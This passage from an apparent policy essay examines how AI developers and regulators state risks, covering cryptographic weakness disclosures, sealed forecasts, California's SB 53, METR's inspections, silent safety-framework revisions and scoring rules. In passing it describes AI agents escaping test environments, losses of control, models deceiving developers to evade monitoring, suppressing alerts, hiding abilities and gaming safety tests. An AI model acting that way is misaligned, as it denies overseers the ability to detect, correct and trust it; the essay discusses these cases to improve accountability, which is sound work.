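The cryptography statement is fragile because outsiders cannot reproduce the check. The official assurances that week were also less independent than they looked. The US agencies made their assessment in consultation with the companies, the companies consulted the government about what to disclose, and Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid", which is evidence that the weakness exists, but not that it poses no immediate threat.

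Anthropic had handled another finding better a few days earlier. On 30 November it published research on a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the work to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, and that they judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) also assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had become "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Readers could compare all three opinions with the published mathematics.

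### Step 5: Say what is unknown and what is withheld

A speaker should distinguish between what nobody knows and what the speaker knows but will not publish. The companies did this fairly well. They announced that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they mentioned helping defenders before adversaries made similar discoveries, which is a plausible reason for withholding them. But they did not say that they were also withholding the names of the algorithms, or list anything they were unsure about.

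People tried to guess which algorithms were affected. Soghoian describes how the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both main families of public-key cryptography were. The programmer Filippo Valsorda compared the algorithms the NSA told people to look for with those it left out, and inferred that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, the group that includes P-256. If he was right, keeping the names secret frightened users of other algorithms without hiding much from attackers. But he may be wrong, because Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA never said the listed algorithms were weak, and that none of them were approved for national security systems to begin with.

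Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a rule for secret evidence. If authors can publish their materials safely, they should. If not, a confidential panel should examine the materials and publish a verdict on whether they are adequate. If even that is too dangerous, the authors may still mention the claim, but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The proposal is untested, and a pilot would handle at most five papers a year. The rule would cover only conference papers, whereas companies make most of their reassurances in reports and announcements. But any speaker could adopt the principle of making a weaker claim when fewer people can check the evidence.

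### How a sealed forecast works

A sealed forecast lets a developer commit to details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer writes down the algorithm, the cost of the attack, the probability and the deadline, deposits the document with a third party such as a standards body, and publishes the document's fingerprint, a short string computed from the text by a standard formula. Changing even a comma would change the fingerprint, so when the third party releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has altered the text.

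The developer must add a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint, or an attacker could find the contents by guessing. With 20 candidate algorithms, 100 possible percentages and 40 possible deadlines, a standard format allows only 80,000 forecasts. An ordinary laptop could compute all their fingerprints in about a second.

A fingerprint alone would not stop a developer from sealing ten contradictory forecasts and later opening the one that came true. The third party should publish a count of the forecasts it holds and eventually open them all. It should also read each forecast at the start to check that it is clear enough to score. The third party needs to be independent of the developer and very secure, since spies would want the forecasts.

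Sealing mainly helps people judge the speaker later. On the day of the announcement, readers learn only that the developer has committed to something, so the public version still needs a probability and some advice.

### Step 6: Say what would change the assessment

The speaker can say what would count as bad news, such as a measurement that crosses a limit, an event elsewhere, or a discovery that undermines the evidence. The most common mistake is to promise to keep monitoring the situation, as Bernanke did in March 2007, without naming any such sign.

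For the cryptographic weaknesses, the companies could have promised to revise their assessment if another laboratory found the same flaw, or if the cost of an attack fell below a stated amount. They could also have named a public demonstration to watch for, such as the breaking of a shorter key. The work of breaking an elliptic-curve key with the best general method previously known doubles with every two bits of length. A 160-bit key therefore takes about 280 trillion times less work to break than a 256-bit key, and should be publicly broken well before the longer one. A new method might not follow this pattern, so the warning could come late or never.

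### Step 7: Fix the resolution criterion and the next update

Besides naming the judge, a resolution criterion should say which evidence will decide the matter and on what date. A writer can test a draft by inventing a few awkward outcomes and asking two people to judge them separately. If they disagree, as they would have over Bernanke's "contained", the wording needs more work.

Encryption is a difficult case because a spy who breaks it has good reason to keep quiet. If a speaker says "Nobody will use this weakness before July 2027", we may never learn whether that was true. The speaker could instead say "No evidence of its use will emerge before July 2027", which can be checked, but should acknowledge that this is a weaker claim.

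The companies' most checkable promise was about their own behaviour. They said they would finish switching their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of June 2027, and critical systems sooner, instead of several years from now as they had planned. Outsiders can test which algorithms public websites accept, but they can't test internal systems, and the companies did not define "critical" or appoint anyone to check. The deadline is still informative, because few companies would hurry such a large job if they thought the danger was many years away. But meeting it wouldn't show whether the public was safe in the meantime.

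The statement should also give a date for the next update, and the speaker should publish that update even if nothing has changed. Otherwise listeners will try to guess what the silence means. According to Soghoian, NIST promised only that a new timetable for retiring the older algorithms would come soon.

### Testing claims about rare catastrophes

Resolution criteria work poorly for very rare events. By the rule of three, a developer who claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 years without one to support the claim.

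A developer can instead forecast a less serious event that happens more often and often comes before the catastrophe. Suppose it forecasts two incidents a quarter in which an agent gets out of its test environment, and seven occur. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing seven or more is

$$P(N \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6}\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.5\%$$

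Either the developer was very unlucky or its forecast was too low. The developer should have said beforehand that seven would trigger a review, so that nobody could argue afterwards about what counted as surprising.

The trigger usually misses smaller errors. If the true rate is four a quarter, double the forecast, seven or more incidents will occur in only 11% of quarters. Counting over a whole year makes such an error easier to detect. The forecast is then eight, and a trigger of 16 would have a 0.8% chance of going off if the forecast were right but a 53% chance if the true rate were double. Because the yearly count takes longer, the regulator might use both triggers.

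Incidents may also come in clusters, because one flaw can let several agents escape. Under a model that allows for this, such as a geometric distribution with the same average of two, the chance of seven or more incidents is about 6%. The developer should therefore state whether it is counting agents, escapes or underlying flaws. OpenAI's reported total of more than 80 losses of control would have been far more informative if the company had forecast a number.

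Even a good forecast of incidents tests only part of the claim about catastrophe. Suppose the developer also assumes that 1 in 1,000 incidents becomes a catastrophe. Two incidents a quarter then imply a yearly risk of about 0.8%, and seven a quarter imply about 2.8%. Counting incidents can correct the estimate of how often they happen, but it is almost no help in checking the 1 in 1,000 assumption. Investigators can learn a little about that assumption by examining how many safeguards each incident got past.

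Some catastrophes may have no precursors, for instance if a much more capable model behaves in a way that earlier ones could not. Incident counts can also mislead, because they rise when a developer installs better monitors and fall when staff stop reporting or agents learn to suppress alerts. A regulator that punished every incident would encourage developers to find fewer. The regulator could avoid this by running its own exercises, in which testers stage an escape and record whether anyone notices.

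### Two improved statements

The drafts below show how a developer and a regulator could have applied these steps to the cryptographic weaknesses. All figures, dates and arrangements in them are invented for illustration and marked with a dagger (†), except the developers' own migration deadline, which is real.

For the developers:

> We have found a weakness in some public-key cryptography used on the internet today. We think there is a 1%† chance that evidence will emerge by 30 June 2027† of anyone using it to read or forge other people's messages. Our experts' estimates ranged from 0.2% to 4%†. This forecast does not cover messages that someone records now and reads later. We put the chance of a practical attack by the end of 2035 at 30%†, so we recommend switching to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible for data that must stay secret until then. Our forecast depends mainly on the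 cost of our method, which would need more than $100 million† of computing for each key. Three outside cryptographers† have examined the method and agree. Nobody has checked our guess about how soon other laboratories will find the weakness. We are withholding the method and the names of the algorithms because they would help attackers. A standards body† holds our full forecast under seal and will open it on 1 July 2029†. We will revise this forecast within two days† if the cost falls below $10 million† or another group finds the weakness. The three cryptographers will announce by 31 July 2027† whether the forecast event has happened. Our next update is on 5 March 2027†. We will finish moving our own systems by 30 June 2027, and an outside auditor† will report our progress each quarter.

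For a regulator:

> Two AI companies have shown us a weakness in some of the cryptography now in use, and our mathematicians† have confirmed it. We put the chance that criminals will use it to steal from the public before the end of 2027† at less than 1 in 1,000†. You do not need to change how you bank or shop online. Install updates when your devices offer them. We put the chance that a foreign state will use it against selected targets in the same period at 5% to 15%†. If you hold information that must stay secret beyond 2030†, replace the encryption that protects it by 30 September 2027†. Other organisations should keep to their existing timetable, because a rushed change can take important systems offline. Our figure for criminals depends on separate estimates by two teams† of the cost of an attack. Our figure for foreign states depends on intelligence that we cannot publish, and our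 analysts disagreed about it. We will raise these figures if we find anyone using the weakness or if an attack becomes much cheaper. A panel of judges and cryptographers with security clearance† will publish a verdict on both forecasts in March 2028†. We will publish an update on the first Monday of every month†.

By giving separate figures for criminals and foreign states, the regulator can reassure most people and urge a few to act quickly without seeming to contradict itself. The advice against rushing responds to Soghoian's worry that panic would push organisations into a huge upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000.

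These versions have drawbacks. Newspapers might report only the highest number, and publishing the cost of an attack could help an attacker decide whether to try. If so, the developer could move that figure into the sealed forecast, but readers would then have less reason to believe the 1%.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Officials may worry that numbers like these would make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website in which people read short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some of the texts expressed uncertainty about a figure, either in words or as a numerical range. A range lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower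 lowered it more.

In a larger experiment with 10,519 people, adding a range to COVID-19 statistics may have made the numbers seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in their source (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

Average effects can hide disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. These studies dealt mostly with estimates of facts or ordinary risks, and people might react differently to a 1% chance of a disaster.

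A confident statement that later proves wrong can reduce trust more than one that admits uncertainty. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half saw a version that sounded certain, and half saw one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those who had seen the certain version lost more trust in the government and more of their intention to get vaccinated. The difference in intention was 0.34 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the certain group would have lost more than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. The study was a single online session, so it did not measure how long these effects would last or whether fewer people would get vaccinated.

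*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* supports the same conclusion with a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. This evidence is weaker, because people who already distrust officials may blame them for doubts they would have had anyway.

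Some advisers recommend erring towards pessimism. NWCPHP's *Don't Over Reassure*, a training page for public health workers, suggests that the public will forgive officials more easily for lowering an estimate later than for raising it. This is probably true of a single emergency, but an official who follows the advice every time will not be calibrated. If an estimate makes full use of the evidence, nobody can predict whether the next revision will raise or lower it on average. Once people notice that the official's estimates nearly always come down, they will start to discount all of them, including the one that turns out to be too low.

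## What makes a false reassurance costly to the speaker

A company that wants people to underestimate a danger can follow every drafting step and simply write down too low a number. To deter it, the expected cost of a false statement has to exceed the gain:

$$p \times F > G$$

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the speaker gains. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in a similar way in 1968. A $1 million penalty with a 20% chance of detection has an expected cost of $200,000, so it deters only falsehoods that gain the speaker less than that. Suppose a company makes $50 million by releasing a model a month early. A $1 million penalty would be too small even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the company would have to commit more than 250 separate violations before the expected penalties exceeded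 its gain.

*F* includes fines, lost customers, legal fees and the departure of staff who no longer trust their employer. The mechanisms below differ in who detects a false statement and who penalizes the speaker for it.

| Mechanism | Who can detect a false statement | Who imposes the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading safety claims | Staff, watchdog groups, the state | California's attorney general | Small penalties, vague claims |
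| Consumer-protection law | Customers, the state | State attorneys general | Slow, and mostly about products on sale |
| Securities law | Investors, usually after a share price falls | Courts and the SEC | Compensates investors, not the public |
| Inspection | Evaluators with inside access | Readers of their reports | The company sets the terms |
| Comparing old and new rules | Anyone who kept the old version | Nobody directly | Few people compare them |
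| Scored forecasts | Anyone | Public opinion | Rare events hardly affect the score |
| Insurance and bonds | Insurers, whoever holds the bond | The same | A catastrophe can exceed the money at stake |
| Prediction markets | Traders | Traders who bet against the speaker | Poor at measuring small chances |

### California's ban on misleading safety claims

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they are following it.

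The ban has an exception for statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so sincerity is not enough. British ministers in 1995 might have met the first condition when they said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef, but they would have had difficulty meeting the second, given what government vets had just found in slaughterhouses.

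The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only the larger developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but owe nothing under it.

An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also made developers' assessments of internally used models confidential. Losing the audits may matter most, because a larger fine has little effect if nobody checks for violations.

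Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could compare these summaries with public statements, and might notice if a company privately expected serious trouble while publicly denying it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. But they receive only the company's own summary, and the public doesn't see it.

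Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual totals, which will be of little use for checking any one company's claims.

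The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers may build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, and false statements about those models could fall outside the ban. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a covered model every year, beginning by January 2027.

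### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 provides no inspectors, so its best source of evidence is probably developers' own staff. The law forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has the heavy burden of proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what they learn from it, excluding any director accused in a report.

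These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent escape would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the new protections, although contractors may run tests or review a model's output. The law also does not protect someone who goes to the press, as the employees who spoke to Axios in November did.

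Even good whistleblower protection can only raise *p*, the chance of detection. If it raised *p* from 20% to 50%, a $1 million penalty would deter gains up to $500,000. American securities law adds an incentive by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and a share of its small penalties would hardly compensate someone for a lost career.

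### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards its own framework required to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

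OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It thought this model lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

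Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depended on measuring long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies and expert judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The law's good-faith exception applies only to statements. The California Legislature made failing to follow one's own framework a separate violation, without that exception. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely misread its own rule. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, and a developer that drafts its own rules has plenty of opportunity to word them in ways that allow a convenient interpretation.

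The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The front of its November complaint against OpenAI does not cite SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, which it can change as needed, and not lie about it.

### Other states, Europe and investors

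Florida and other states have brought consumer-protection suits against AI companies. Kentucky, for instance, sued the chatbot maker Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children and how the company presented its product. As in California's suit against OpenAI, the state usually does not have to prove an intent to deceive. And because there are fifty state attorneys general, a company can still be sued if one of them loses interest. But these laws work best when a customer relied on a claim about a product, and many of the most important claims about AI safety concern models that are not for sale.

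In the European Union, companies' main duties are to the regulator. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for offences that include giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. At a 20% chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter gains of up to $120 million, 600 times the figure for a single SB 53 violation. However, the Act's information duties do not include a general ban on misleading the public, so a company could answer the Commission accurately and still exaggerate in a blog post.

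Investors have the largest sums at stake. If the documents for a public share offering contain a material misstatement, buyers can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. For most other public statements, investors must prove intent or recklessness, although the SEC can act on negligence alone, as it did against Boeing. A 1% fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion costs shareholders $10 billion, or 10,000 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. Companies usually settle such suits for a small part of the claimed losses, but even that could be large.

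Securities law measures harm by the share price, which can be a poor guide to public danger. If shareholders learn that a claim about a model's safety was false but don't expect this to affect profits, the price may not fall, leaving them no loss to sue over. The company also pays any settlement from its own funds, so current shareholders largely compensate earlier ones, and the executive who made the statement may pay nothing.

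This law also leads companies to list every conceivable risk in their filings. A long list protects a company because the company can later point to the relevant line, but readers can't tell which risks its executives worry about.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

A penalty for false statements gives companies a reason to publish "we take safety seriously" instead of "fewer than three escapes this quarter," because only the second can be wrong. They likewise have a reason to make vague promises in their frameworks, because precise ones are easier to break. After prosecutors charged the L'Aquila scientists, Boschi stopped giving journalists his opinion.

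A 1995 change in US law provides better evidence than the example of one seismologist. Congress made it harder for American investors to sue over forecasts that a company had made with suitable warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared technology and drug companies' forecasts before and after the change. In the first year, both the number of companies issuing forecasts and the number of forecasts per company rose, with no clear change in accuracy. This suggests that companies had been withholding some useful information from the public for fear of lawsuits.

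The finding also suggests that protecting honest forecasts encourages them without making them worse. SB 53's good-faith exception could have the same effect on AI developers' forecasts. After an accident, a developer that had published a 2% risk and its reasons would have a strong defence if 2% was reasonable on the evidence, much stronger than if it had published "safe".

A law can also prevent companies from staying silent. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can comply with a page of generalities. This would be harder if the law required the company to state the probability of a specific event within a specific period.

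Some silence might also do no harm, because people lose no information when a company stops calling its models "safe" if it would have said so whatever the evidence. It would be more worrying if companies stopped issuing warnings. If California uses OpenAI's 2025 warning about sandboxes against OpenAI in court, lawyers will advise the next company to leave such warnings out.

American courts face a similar problem when a company repairs a dangerous product after an accident. If the repair counted as an admission of fault, companies would hesitate to make it, so the federal rules of evidence generally bar its use to prove negligence. A legislature could give published risk estimates similar protection if the company had acted on them, but it should not protect a company that predicted a danger accurately and then ignored it.

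### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspection makes a false reassurance more likely to be detected before an accident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that METR would be the first to get this access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

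METR's team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Under the publishing terms described in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot block a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

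The first large report under close access was METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from it, which allowed Anthropic to remove much of the key evidence. The terms may have been this broad because the work started in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories. Later reports will show whether Anthropic removes less evidence under those categories.

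In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Inspection has already exposed a gap between public and private wording. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was probably true as a best estimate.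 But a doubling was one of Anthropic's own warning signs, so readers needed to know how close it was, and they would not have found out without METR.

### The dispute over METR's independence

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that any of this will restrain Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is too close to the company, too small, and involved only as long as Anthropic wants it to be.

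METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The argument about money is less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected its money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. By August 2026 METR had secured about $71 million in commitments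 over six months, so the RAND money is a fairly small part of its funding, though the sources of the rest also matter.

METR's behaviour counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, something an evaluator eager to please would have avoided. It also told readers how much Anthropic had removed. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was the more important question, and outsiders cannot rule out that friendship made agreeing easier.

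Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The company has already shown that it will decline inspection. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), it chose in September 2026 not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. METR itself called for "formal arrangements and access commitments" in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it described its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots.

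A law could fix part of this by requiring inspection and letting a regulator choose the inspector, but it could not supply the science needed for a standard to audit against. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, partly because companies' safety claims are so loosely structured. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

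### Changes that developers do not announce

A safety framework should provide such a standard, but the developer can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. The study counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, or the strength of the obligation.

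Zhu then asked what readers could learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. On the strict count, a change was silent unless readers could learn from the account that the commitment, or its group, had changed and in which direction. On the lenient count, a change was silent only if the account mentioned neither the commitment nor its group. Of 392 material changes in the eight pairs with an account, 64% were silent on the strict count and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account.

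Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings had the higher silent rate in seven of the eight pairs.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, had referred to AI research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. METR had used the same kind of figure to challenge Anthropic.

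Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Of the 86 material changes in that revision, 58 were silent on a strict count and 27 on a lenient one. Those 27 include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled disputed cases, and further runs of Claude models checked the results. No other person coded the documents independently. The model coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether an account had fully announced a change or only hinted at it, and the gap between 64% and 30% depends on that distinction. Splitting one commitment into three also raises the count, and when Zhu counted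 by section instead, the two figures fell to 49% and 20%. The finding about weakenings held up when other models did the coding. The pattern might have a fairly innocent cause, since people who write announcements tend to describe the new things they are proud of.

SB 53 requires developers who change their framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Silence about changes was no less common in revisions completed after the law took effect (67%) than before (60%), though eight pairs are too few to judge the law's effect. A company can explain why its framework changed without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline would supply most of that information.

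The 30-day period also weakens the ban on developers breaking their own frameworks. If a model fails a developer's rules, the developer appears free to loosen them before release and publish the new text up to a month later. A legislature could close this gap by making weaker rules take effect only some weeks after the developer publishes them.

### Scoring published forecasts

If developers published probabilities for many checkable events each year, anyone could score them without a subpoena. Suppose a developer gives each of 50 unrelated incidents a 1% chance, and critics will call it overconfident if three or more occur. They would wrongly do so 1.4% of the time if the developer were calibrated, and rightly do so 89% of the time if the true risks were 10%. The penalty is damage to the developer's reputation, so it depends on people noticing and on someone other than the developer choosing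 the 50 events.

For single rare events, the choice of score matters. A developer that believes the chance of a disaster is 10% but announces 1% adds $(0.01 - 0.10)^2 = 0.0081$ to its expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the expected addition is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.14$$

The table shows what happens when the event is rarer but the developer still understates it tenfold.

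| Believed chance | Announced chance | Expected addition to Brier score | Expected addition to logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the Brier penalty for understating its risk falls by a factor of 100, and the logarithmic penalty falls by a factor of 10. For a one-in-a-thousand disaster, the Brier penalty is almost zero.

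The logarithmic score is better, but it must still meet the deterrence condition. Suppose a developer believes the risk of disaster is 10% but gains $10 million by announcing 1%, and a regulator charges it in proportion to its logarithmic score. To cancel the gain on average, the charge must be about $69 million per point. Understating the risk then costs the developer an extra $159 million if the disaster happens and saves it $6.6 million if it doesn't. The extra charge has to be larger when the disaster is less likely, because the disaster is what exposes the false number. For a developer that believes 1% and announces 0.1% for the same gain, it has to be about $1.6 billion.

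### Insurance, bonds and prediction markets

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to check a developer's safety claims. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident at 1 in 1,000 should expect to pay a little over $1 million a year for cover. If every insurer asks for $10 million, either they think the risk is nearer 1 in 100 or they know too little to charge less. Both would be useful for the public to know. Lying to an insurer is also costly, because the insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the customer misrepresented the risk.

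Insurance works less well for the largest dangers. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the policy covers $1 billion, the premium reflects only a thousandth of the loss. The nuclear industry has had this problem since its early days, and in 1957 Congress capped American operators' liability for an accident, partly because insurers would not cover the full amount. A cap keeps insurance available, but much of the possible loss is then left out of the premium.

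A developer posts a bond by depositing money with a third party, and forfeits it if a named event occurs. Suppose releasing a model would earn $50 million and the bond is $1 billion. A developer that believes the risk of the event is 0.1% expects to lose $1 million of the bond, so it goes ahead. One that believes the risk is 10% expects to lose $100 million, so it would do better to wait. Posting the bond is therefore evidence that the developer believes the risk is low, whereas it could announce a 0.1% risk at no cost whatever it believed.

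The deposit has to be money that will still be available if the speaker goes bankrupt. American law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring land after mining, but some states let large companies offer their own financial strength as the guarantee. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, just when regulators might have needed the money. An AI developer whose model had caused a catastrophe could also go bankrupt, and even a secure deposit would be useless if the catastrophe left nobody alive to collect it.

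In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A developer that announces a 0.1% chance of failure while the market stands at 15% will have to explain the difference. Employees who know the announced figure is wrong could profit by trading, and their trades would add their knowledge to the price, though their employer might forbid it and an exchange might treat it as insider dealing.

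Prediction markets are unreliable for the small probabilities that matter here. Suppose a one-year contract trades at 2 cents and a trader is sure the event will not happen. Betting against it ties up 98 cents for a year to earn 2 cents, a return of about 2%. If a savings account pays 4%, the bet isn't worthwhile, so the price can stay at 2 cents whether the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Some exchanges reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' deposits, but fees and thin trading can still distort these prices. A market on whether agents will escape from a developer's test environment this quarter would probably be more informative than one on whether they will cause a catastrophe.
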